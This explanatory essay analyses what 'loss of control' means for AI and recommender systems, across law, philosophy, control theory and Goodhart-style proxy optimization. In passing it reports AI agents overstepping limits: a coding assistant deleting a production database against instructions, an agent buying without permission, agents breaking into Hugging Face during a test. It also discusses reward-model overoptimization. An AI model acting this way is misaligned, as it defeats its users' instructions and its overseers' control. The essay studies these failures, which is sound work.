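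California's SB 53, a state law passed in 2025, does not define loss of control. It requires developers to report loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The reporting requirement therefore depends on the harm done, not on how much control the developer still has.

None of the four texts covers ordinary ranking software. SB 53 applies to broadly capable models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Senate bill also concerns advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report deals with general-purpose AI, systems that can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the EU code's chapter on loss of control, applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". EU law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.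 The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. A model that predicts likes and replies is not general-purpose, so it falls outside these texts however many people use it. Large feeds in the EU come under the Digital Services Act instead.

The boundary can separate systems that have much the same flaw. A chatbot that flatters people because its makers tuned it on users' approval is following a bad proxy objective, as a feed may be, but the EU code can apply to the chatbot's underlying model. Even then, regulators might not call the flattery loss of control, because the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the code lists the manipulation of behaviour and opinion as a separate risk. X's feed is a mixed case because it now uses Grok, a general-purpose model. Under the code, providers should consider the other software that may include their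 model, so the code could apply to Grok's role in the feed without covering the ranker.

These texts apply much more easily to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

People can disagree about how broadly to read the EU code, even for systems it covers. Stix and colleagues describe a coding assistant that erased a company's entire production database after explicit instructions not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that bought something without permission when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Both systems failed to follow directions reliably, so both seem to meet the definition. But Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant to include such minor cases, because the code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact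 on the EU market and be able to spread widely. They also argue, based on their own survey of the literature, that AI researchers don't use the term for small failures.

### A scale from deviation to extinction

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can eventually contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction.

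One approach places events on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. On this approach, interrupting harm does not require undoing it, just as someone can stop a row of dominoes partway through its fall without standing the fallen ones back up.

To see where researchers' worries fall on the scale, they reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in detail how AI could cause some outcome, and kept those that matched at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the EU's. This left 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were specific enough for them to estimate an economic cost.

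The costs ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. To fit them on one graph, Stix and colleagues used a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, a cost of $1 scores 0, and each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. Four of the scenarios ended in human extinction, which is at the top of the scale. The other eight, which included pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure, counted as bounded loss of control.

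Stix and colleagues set the border between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses, or 62 on the scale. They adjusted for inflation a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused at least that much in losses. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so they could have chosen a much lower border.

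The cheapest scenario Stix and colleagues found was at about 71, well above the border. They infer that loss of control does not include smaller events or anything AI has done so far. This is weak evidence, because works about the future dangers of AI tend to concentrate on disasters. The argument is also partly circular, because they used the EU definition to help choose the scenarios and then used the scenarios to interpret it. They also report that most of the works they reviewed did not use the phrase "loss of control".

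A more serious weakness is that Stix and colleagues made one economic estimate for each scenario and used it for both the severity and persistence axes. They reasoned that harm which is harder to interrupt will usually last longer and therefore cost more. Because each scenario's two scores are identical, the graph cannot show whether severity and persistence go together. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ, but believe that they are nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios.

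The amount of harm a feed does can differ widely from how hard that harm is to contain. Suppose a feed does $1 worth of harm a year to each of its billion users, and its engineers could stop this in an hour by changing one weight. After two years, the total harm is $2 billion, which is about 63 on both axes, so the method would classify it as bounded loss of control, which is supposed to be difficult to contain. A small feed that nobody could repair might do only $1 million of harm and count as a deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain. For feeds, it would be better to measure persistence separately, for example by the time and cost of a repair.

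The three degrees can still be useful without exact numbers. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes them as approximate and recommends that different degrees carry different legal obligations. The degrees are less suited to the slow process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, since the playbook leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain. But it warns that loss of control can develop gradually and unnoticed, and that people may find it hard to say when it happened.

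### The two-post feed under each definition

In the original two-post feed with w = 10, the team hoped for good conversation and got quarrels, which have hurt nobody physically. One engineer understands what the reply weight does and accepts responsibility for it. The team has just learned of the quarrels, and it can put the helpful post back on top by lowering w to 1.

| Definition | Does it cover this feed? | Has the team lost control? | Reason |
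|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to match behaviour to one's aims and keep it there | Yes | No, if the repair lasts | The team can change the weight |
| Meaningful human control: tracking | Yes | Yes | The score treats a quarrel and a friendly argument alike |
| Meaningful human control: tracing | Yes | No | One engineer understands the feed and accepts responsibility |
| Responsibility gap | Yes, since its model learns | Not enough to excuse it | People chose the weight and could have measured the quarrels |
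| Control gap | Yes, at least through the firm | Probably not | Insults about washing machines are a small risk |
| EU code of practice | No | Arguably | The team can modify the feed and shut it down, but did not get the result it wanted |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | No | There is a clear path to regaining control |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Yes, if "intended" means the result hoped for | The feed pursues replies, and the team wanted good conversation |
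| California's SB 53 | No | No reportable incident | Nobody has died or suffered bodily injury |
| Apollo Research's scale | Yes, by analogy | No, only a deviation | The harm is small and easy to contain |

The feed is not under meaningful human control because it fails the tracking condition, even though it meets the tracing condition and the team can repair it. Being able to repair the feed is control in a different sense, since tracking depends on how the feed behaves now, not on what the team could do next.

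Some of these verdicts would change if the repair failed. Suppose the team lowers w to 1 but the quarrels continue, because authors have learned that insults get attention. The team would then be unable to match the feed to its aims, which would strengthen the case that it cannot "reliably direct" the feed. The harm would also be more persistent. But the 2025 wording of the International AI Safety Report would still not apply, as long as the team could replace the feed with a chronological one.

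The feed can go from failing the tracking test to passing it without any change to the software. If the team reads the quarrels, decides it likes the extra replies and keeps w at 10 for that reason, the feed now does what the team wants and passes, although users see exactly the same posts as before.

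## Can designers control what they do not understand?

The team behind the two-post feed can set the reply weight to any value, but if nobody on the team knows what a weight of 10 will do, it is not obvious that the team controls the feed. Philosophers have long debated the general problem, and they usually hold that people are responsible for something only if they had control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. If these conditions are separate, an ignorant team may control its feed but have an excuse for the quarrels, whereas the team never controlled the quarrels if control requires knowledge.

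### One condition or two

Imagine a man at a safe with a five-digit code. He can enter any of the 100,000 possible codes, but he doesn't know which one opens the door. We could say that he controls the door and lacks only knowledge, or that he controls the keypad but not the door.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the orthodox view is that the two conditions are separate. Its defenders include John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory is the basis for the tracking and tracing conditions. Alfred Mele and Neil Levy are among those who treat knowledge as part of control.

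Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, compares the two sides through a few small cases. In one adapted from Fischer and Ravizza, Kit, a driver, backs carefully out of his garage and kills a kitten that he had no way of knowing about. He seems to be in full control of the car, so his ignorance, rather than a lack of control, seems to excuse him. Mele disagrees, arguing that Kit controlled the wheel and the pedal but did not freely kill the kitten, because nobody does a thing freely without knowing that he is doing it. In a similar case from Levy, a grandfather gives peanut butter to a child without knowing that she is allergic to it. Levy thinks he would have had control over her reaction only if he had known about the allergy.

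Montminy answers that the grandfather freely serves peanut butter and knows that he is serving it, but doesn't know that serving it is wrong. Control over an action requires knowing what one is doing, but blame also requires that one knows, or should know, that the action is wrong. Montminy concludes that there are two conditions after all.

An engineer who sets the reply weight to 10 knows that she is setting it to 10, so she controls the weight. If she has no idea that quarrels will follow, Mele and Levy would say that she does not control the quarrels. Montminy can agree, since he grants that Kit does not freely kill the kitten. The two sides disagree about why the engineer is not to blame for setting the weight.

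A designer's ignorance may still be her own fault. Montminy discusses a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car and forgets it while chatting with other parents. She had all the evidence she needed and was capable of remembering, so on one view she should have known. A team that stores every reply and never reads any is in a similar position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains a more lenient view, "strong internalism", on which ignorance excuses people unless it results from something they did while consciously believing it was wrong. On this view, the team is to blame only if someone skipped a check while thinking it ought to be made. Supporters of the view accept that we would have to withdraw most of the blame we now assign.

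Knowing about an effect is not enough for control either. The man at the safe knows that the right code would open the door, but he doesn't know how to open it. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Montminy also discusses, takes this kind of know-how to be the control that intentional action involves. If he types 23087 at random and the door opens, he was lucky. *Robustness and Up-to-us-ness* quotes a term for such possibilities, a "mere alternative", meaning something a person might do but has no ability to bring about except through circumstances outside her control.

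### Some setting works, but which one?

Logicians have made this difference exact. *Constructive Knowledge*, by Jamroga and Ågotnes, gives the example of a robber in a bank vault who wants to open a safe whose code is 23087. If he types the wrong code, the vault door closes and traps him. He knows that some plan would succeed, namely typing the right code, but he cannot be sure of opening the safe because he does not know which code is right.

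*Beyond knowing that* (2016) expresses the difference through the order of two symbols, K ("the agent knows that") and ∃x ("there is some x such that"). Here, φ(x) means that plan x works.

K∃x φ(x): the agent knows that some plan works.

∃x Kφ(x): there is some plan that the agent knows to work.

An agent who knows that some action will achieve her goal can act on that knowledge only if she also knows which action it is. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) illustrates the difference with a game in which a player knows that one of her moves will win but does not know which one.

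Jamroga and Ågotnes count a plan as usable only if it prescribes the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. This rules out the plan "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001; and so on." The plan covers every case, but the robber can't follow it because every case looks the same to him. They point out that an earlier logic lacked this rule and so wrongly implied that the robber could open the safe.

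The rule also shows when ignorance does no harm. In *Together We Know How to Achieve*, Naumov and Tao (2017) describe a traveller at a fork who knows that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. They then change the example so that the left road leads to prosperity in both of the situations she cannot tell apart. She still does not know which situation she is in, but she now knows how to reach prosperity, because going left works in either.

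Twitter's engineers found that ranking tweets favoured right-wing parties. They knew they could remove this effect by giving up ranking, but they didn't know how to remove it while still ranking tweets.

The people who know what to do may also not be the ones who can do it. Naumov and Tao describe three voters, any two of whom can decide the result. One pair knows that it can win but not how to vote, while another pair knows how. Similarly, a platform's ranking team may be able to change the weights without knowing about the quarrels, while the moderators read the quarrels but cannot change the weights. Naumov and Tao treat a group as knowing whatever its members would know if they pooled their information. That assumption is generous for a firm, where the two teams may never speak. Jamroga and Ågotnes give a more encouraging example, in which a company hires consultants to devise a plan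 for its staff to carry out. The staff need not understand the problem themselves, provided that they receive the plan.

Memory also matters. In another version of the fork, the traveller chooses how she gets there, and her choice determines which situation she is in. She knows which road to take if she remembers that choice, but has to guess if she forgets it. Engineers can end up in the same position if they keep no record of their changes.

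Naumov and Tao's logic describes engineers poorly because, in it, anyone who does not know how to reach a goal knows that she doesn't. This is true of the robber. But an engineer can be wrongly sure that a change will reduce quarrels, and she is then more likely to make the change without testing it.

Designers who know that some setting works can find out which one by testing. If wrong codes had no penalty, the robber could try all 100,000 in order. At five seconds each, this would take just under six days, and he would know from the start that one of them would work. Designers can test settings on a live feed in the same way. This fails if a wrong setting does lasting damage, as when a wrong code traps the robber, or if the people running the test cannot tell whether a setting has worked.

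### A feed with a hidden quantity

A feed's engineers see only what they measure. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman distinguished controllability from observability. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of settings will take it to any other state in a finite time. It is observable if the measurements and a record of the settings are enough to work out what state it started in. Wiener's patient with ataxia had sound muscles but no sense of where his limbs were, so he had something like controllability without observability.

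Take an invented feed that changes from week to week. Let x₁ be engagement and x₂ hostility, both measured from their usual levels, and let u be how far the team has raised the reply weight. The feed follows the rule

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with A = [[0.5, 0], [0.2, 0.9]] and B = (1, 0).

Written out, this is

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.2x₁(t) + 0.9x₂(t).

Half of any extra engagement carries over to the next week. Engagement also increases hostility, nine tenths of which carries over. The team measures only engagement.

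Kalman's test for controllability places B and AB side by side as columns. (With n quantities instead of two, the columns run up to Aⁿ⁻¹B.) The system is controllable if the rank of the result, meaning the number of independent columns, equals the number of quantities. Here AB = (0.5, 0.2), so

[B AB] = [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.2]].

Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the feed is controllable. The team cannot adjust hostility directly but can control it through engagement.

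The test for observability stacks rows instead. Let C = (1, 0) represent the measurement, which picks out engagement and ignores hostility. Then CA = (0.5, 0), and the stack is

[[1, 0], [0.5, 0]].

The lower row is half the upper one, so the rank is only 1 and the feed is not observable. The team will learn nothing about the level of hostility, however long it records engagement.

Suppose both quantities start at zero and the team sets u = 1 and leaves it there.

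| Week | Engagement (measured) | Hostility (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| Final level | 2 | 4 |

After five weeks, engagement has completed 97% of its rise, but hostility only 27%. A team that ended its experiment then would see a gain in engagement that had almost levelled off, but would miss most of the rise in hostility.

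Collecting more of the same data would not help, but the feed would be observable if the team measured hostility instead of engagement. C would then be (0, 1) and CA would be (0.2, 0.9), and the team could work out engagement from two successive measurements of hostility. With hostility at 0.78 in week 4 and 1.08 in week 5, the rule gives an engagement of about 1.9 in week 4, which matches the table.

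The team's inability to detect hostility also depends on the zero at the top right of A, which means that hostility has no effect on engagement. If hostility drove people away, a team that knew the rule could detect it in the engagement figures. This might happen in a real feed, though perhaps only after many people had left.

Someone who knew the rule and the starting state could steer this feed without measuring anything, by calculating the hostility each week. To make hostility settle at 1 instead of 4, for example, she would set u to 0.25. She could do this even without knowing the starting state, because any error in her estimate of hostility would shrink by 10% a week.

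The designer can control hostility without measuring it only if her rule is right. If 95% of hostility carries over each week instead of the 90% she assumed, hostility will settle at 2 instead of her target of 1. Engagement will be exactly what she expected, so nothing she measures will reveal the mistake. She could hardly have learned how much hostility carries over unless somebody had once measured it.

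Kalman's controllability is also weaker than it sounds, because his test puts no limit on the settings. After week 5, the team could return both quantities to normal in two weeks by setting u to −7.1 and then to 3.1, but engagement would temporarily fall to 6.1 below its usual level, about three times the largest rise the change had caused. A firm could therefore have some control over hostility but be unwilling to use it because of the lost engagement.

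A feed can also have the opposite fault. Suppose A is [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.02]], B is unchanged, and the team can measure both quantities perfectly. Hostility now grows by 2% a week on its own, perhaps because of a bitter election, and doubles every 35 weeks. AB is (0.5, 0), which is half of B, so the rank is 1 and the system is not controllable. The team can see hostility growing but cannot slow it by changing the reply weight.

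These two feeds show quite clearly how the loss-of-control view differs from the opacity view. Better measurement would solve the first team's problem but would not help the second team, which needs a new way to control its feed, such as a penalty on hostile replies.

Safety engineers use a similar division when they look for the causes of accidents. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a method from industries where failures can kill. They examine each part of a control system: how the controller chooses actions, its model of what it controls, the controlled process, the actuators that carry out its decisions, the sensors, and the delays between them. The first team has a faulty sensor, the engineer with the wrong figure has a faulty model, and the team facing the election lacks an actuator. Barrett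 and colleagues call any such failure loss of control if it takes the system outside its safe limits, even when every AI in it works exactly as trained. By this definition, opacity is one of the causes of loss of control rather than an alternative to it.

### Must a good controller be a model?

A 1970 theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seems to show that control requires understanding. Their paper is titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If that were true in the everyday sense of "model", a team without a working picture of its neural network could not regulate its feed well.

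They proved something narrower. A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

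An invented feed shows what follows. The share of quarrels depends on the kind of day and on the reply weight.

| | Low weight | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Day of a cup final | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Election day | 5% | 10% | 30% |

A team can hold quarrels at 5% by using the medium weight on quiet days and the low weight on the others. This rule gives one response to each state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always has this form. If a regulator gave different responses to the same state and they led to different outcomes, it could always lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting towards whichever was already more common. If the responses led to the same outcome, it could drop all but one of them without changing the outcome.

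The team's rule doesn't explain why elections make people quarrel. It doesn't distinguish elections from cup finals, because the same weight suits both. No one has to understand the rule either, since it could be a table in a configuration file that an automatic search filled in. The theorem also applies only to the best regulators, so a team that kept quarrels between 4% and 7% by a looser method would not contradict it.

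"Good" also does not mean good for users. A rule that used the high weight on quiet days and the medium weight on the others would hold quarrels at 10%. The entropy would again be zero, so by Conant and Ashby's measure this rule is as good as the one that produces half as many quarrels.

The team in the example does have to recognise quiet days. If it couldn't, it would have to use the same weight every day, and the share of quarrels would vary. More generally, a controller has to distinguish the conditions that call for different responses. In a feed, there may be far fewer of these than the conditions its network distinguishes internally.

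### Limiting what opaque machines decide

The philosopher Scott Robbins also doubts that people need an explanation of a machine to control it. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), he examines the demand that AI be able to explain itself, which is common in the principles published by companies and campaign groups. He thinks the main purpose of this demand is control, because a person who knows the reasons behind an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it.

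Robbins thinks the demand for an explanation applies to decisions, not to whatever makes them. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain why, but if she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is a good enough answer. A loan refusal needs an explanation whether a person or a program made it, but many other uses of opaque software do not. When a bank's program flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm the payment, so the bank mainly needs to know how often the program is right. Another program, which listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, recognised cardiac arrest 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

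Robbins says that this program cannot cause harm, because any case it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. But he adds in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no heart attack unless the program reports one, which casts doubt on his claim. The emergency service would have to study its operators to find out whether they do this, because even a perfect explanation of the program would not show how they respond to it.

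Robbins argues that when a decision does need explaining, people can use the explanation to check it only if they already know which reasons are acceptable. But if they know that, he argues, they could write those reasons into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

Designers can exercise some control over a system without fully understanding it. A loan officer can reject an applicant's height as a reason without knowing exactly how to weigh income against debt. Engineers can also know that a reason matters without being able to write a rule that detects it. A ranking team may agree that hostility should count against a post, even though nobody could list every way of being hostile. Ranking systems address this problem by using opaque models to make predictions and a short formula that anyone on the team can read to turn those predictions into a score.

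Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, recommends a similar division. He would let opaque machines make only descriptive decisions, which people can verify if they need to, and leave evaluation to people. A camera system could report that a man is alone and loitering, but a person should decide whether he is suspicious. Otherwise, Robbins warns, people would lose control over what makes someone count as suspicious.

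The prediction that a viewer will reply to a post is descriptive, and engineers can check it against the log. "Low quality", one of the labels that X's Grok model can give a post, is an evaluation, so Robbins would not leave it to the machine. "Hostile" is harder to classify because it is both a description and a condemnation. A team could train its model to predict whether human raters would call a reply hostile, and check a sample of the predictions against raters' judgments. The model would still apply the raters' standard to millions of replies that no rater had seen.

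Even a strict version of Robbins's rule would not have stopped the two-post feed from filling with quarrels. The feed's model makes only descriptive predictions, which may all be accurate, and people chose the weight of 10. They did not know what that choice would lead to. The rule leaves the choice of values to people, but they can follow it without understanding what those values will do in a formula.

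His focus on single decisions causes a related problem. Putting one irritating post at the top of one person's screen is about as harmless as a bad move in a board game, so by his test it hardly needs an explanation. Doing so a billion times a day may change how people in a country argue, but applying his test to one decision at a time would not reveal this.

### Which kinds of ignorance take control away

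A team that neither measures an effect nor can predict it has no control over it. Hostility may stay low for years by luck, but the team could not bring it back down if it rose. The philosophers van de Poel and Sand describe risks that nobody can know about until they have occurred, and treat this as a lack of control. Control over such a risk can begin only after the first harm, and only if someone is looking for it.

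A team that sees the quarrels but does not know which change would reduce them is like the robber in the vault, because it controls its settings but not the result. It can gain control of the result without discovering the cause if some change works whatever the cause is, or if it can try several changes and watch what happens. Facebook, for example, adopted its reshare repair after early tests showed that it worked.

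Designers can control a network's effects without knowing what happens inside it. The team in the regulator example kept quarrels at 5% without knowing anything about its model's internal calculations. Designers can therefore have this control despite what Humphreys calls essential opacity, which no person or group could ever remove from a large network.

Designers can control a system they do not understand only under conditions they have tested. A team that has measured the effect of the weight its ranking algorithm gives to replies in quiet weeks does not know the effect during an election. Users may also change how they write, so that a weight that used to produce friendly arguments starts to produce insults. If the team understood the mechanism, it might foresee such changes. Otherwise, it has to keep measuring, notice the change and find a new setting.

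If designers find problems only by measuring a system's effects afterwards, most feeds will have some bad weeks. That method is no use for a system whose first serious mistake would be permanent, like the nuclear launch machine that Wiener imagined. Its designers would have to predict its behaviour in conditions they had never tried, which would probably require knowing a good deal about how it works inside.

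## Does the system disobey its designers or follow a flawed target?

The two-post feed follows its written target exactly, but that target is replies, which are not the same as good conversation. Most complaints about ranking systems involve this kind of mismatch. The harm depends on how the proxy objective departs from what the designers want and how strongly the system optimizes the proxy.

### Picking the highest score

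Even an unbiased measure misleads people who use it to pick winners. Suppose each post has a true value v that nobody can observe, and its score p is that value plus a random error e. Value and error are independent, and both are normally distributed (bell-shaped) with a mean of zero. The expected value of a post with score p is then

E[v | p] = p × var(v) / (var(v) + var(e))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1 for value and 2 for error, a post that scores 5 has an expected value of only 5 × 1/(1 + 4) = 1. The other 4 points are probably luck.

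On these assumptions, a ranker that scores 512 posts, as LinkedIn's typically does, would give its top post a score of about 6.8. That post's expected value is about 1.4, while the most valuable of the 512 is worth about 3.

This failure is mild because posts with higher scores are still better on average. The team should keep choosing the top one but expect less of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true value would always rise with the proxy if this were the only problem, but in their experiments it didn't always rise.

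They studied reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to tune chatbots. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let one large reward model stand in for the people and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller models learned from up to 90,000 of its comparisons and served as proxies. As the researchers selected harder for a high proxy score, the true score rose and then fell. When they selected by taking the best of many answers, the true gain followed the curve

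R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original ones, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and going twice that far wipes it out.

### Rare but enormous errors

Selection can also do worse than the first formula predicts if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, the values and the error's standard deviation of 2 could stay the same while the probability density of an error e becomes proportional to 1/(4 + e²)². Most errors would then be smaller than before, but a few would be far larger.

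| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

When the errors have heavy tails, a score of 3 indicates a better post than it did before, but a post that scores 20 is hardly better than average. A true value near 20 is so improbable that a huge error almost certainly produced the score.

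Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of whatever passes a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption of independence. They found that dependence between value and error does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but they give an example with heavy-tailed error in which optimizing the proxy too far does harm.

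Heavy tails may not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues examined two other reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, though they doubt that real errors are independent of value.

Feeds may be more exposed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that feedback loops between a recommender and its users could produce heavy-tailed errors. Facebook's post scores had no upper limit in 2019, and their distribution had an extreme tail. Capping the score is a simple remedy, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case.

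### Leaving out part of what matters

Better data or a cap would not help the two-post feed, because its formula has no term for hostility. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed targets that omit something people care about. One of their examples is a recommender whose designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system's target includes only revenue and engagement quality.

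Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

| Stage | Revenue + quality (the target) | Diversity + well-being (left out) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| All four equal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Target at its maximum | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the designers are right to be pleased. Later, the system sacrifices more and more of what they left out of the target for ever smaller gains on it, and the last gain of about 0.1 reduces the total value to them by nearly 2.

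Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, every incomplete target eventually does this, whichever items it omits, and that the loss can be as large as you like. The conditions are demanding:

- People always want more of each item, and the items compete for a limited resource.
- The system pursues one fixed target as far as it can go.
- Pushing far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
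- At least one omitted item can fall low enough to outweigh the gains.

Real feeds may not meet all of these conditions. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops there. A firm can also stop while it still has a net gain, and a team that stopped when all four were equal would have gained 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can keep gaining if they change the target often enough to favour whatever matters most at the time, provided that the system wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast for them. They must also be able to observe the items the target omits, which a team that records only replies cannot do.

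A target can also go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal, as the two-post feed does with replies. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small reward for the means can stop a system from pursuing the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 50 steps each time, while the target mistakenly gives 5 for every step spent at a useful intermediate stage. Reaching the goal repeatedly gives an average of 2 per step and waiting at the stage gives 5, so a system that maximises the target never reaches the goal.

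### Users who scroll longer than they want to

A platform could aim only to make its users happy, with no interest in revenue, and still choose a bad target. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guests may have loved the crisps, or they may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. If they had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

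In their model, each user has a considered side and an impulsive side. After each item, the considered side wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough and gets nothing from further items. But with probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Let v be the average value of an item while the considered side is still interested, and W the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. Then, on average,

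benefit of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers the part after that. A user whose expected benefit is negative stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
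| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Slightly more so | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The platform measures only the length of visits. It cannot distinguish content that doubles the user's benefit from content that destroys it, because both produce visits of 20 items. If it keeps making content more moreish, its figures improve steadily until users suddenly quit "cold turkey", after the harm has been done.

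Kleinberg and colleagues allow that engagement can be a good guide when moreish content is also more valuable, because time spent and benefit then rise together up to a point. They also treat the user's considered preferences as the real ones, so someone who sees some worth in an idle hour of scrolling would judge the harm to be smaller.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a similar conflict with 150 users and a system that recommends one video a day. A system given both the users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish the video about 77% of the time, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish only 46% of the time, but left them better off. The sizes of these effects depend on the model's assumptions, including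 that weaknesses affect viewing as strongly as tastes do.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether a real ranking system had this fault by auditing Twitter without its help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

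The table gives the average difference between ranked and newest-first tweets, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked political tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (+0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them (−0.17). Milli and colleagues had expected ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether users come back. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

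The audit supports the theory only in part. Engagement was a poor guide to what people wanted from political tweets, but they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment.

Milli and colleagues also tried a different target, picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. What users ask for is thus another proxy, and it would also disappoint a team that wanted citizens to hear from their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets,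 they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

None of this shows what Twitter's designers wanted. The company's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so if the designers wanted that, the system worked as intended.

### Training language models to win an audience

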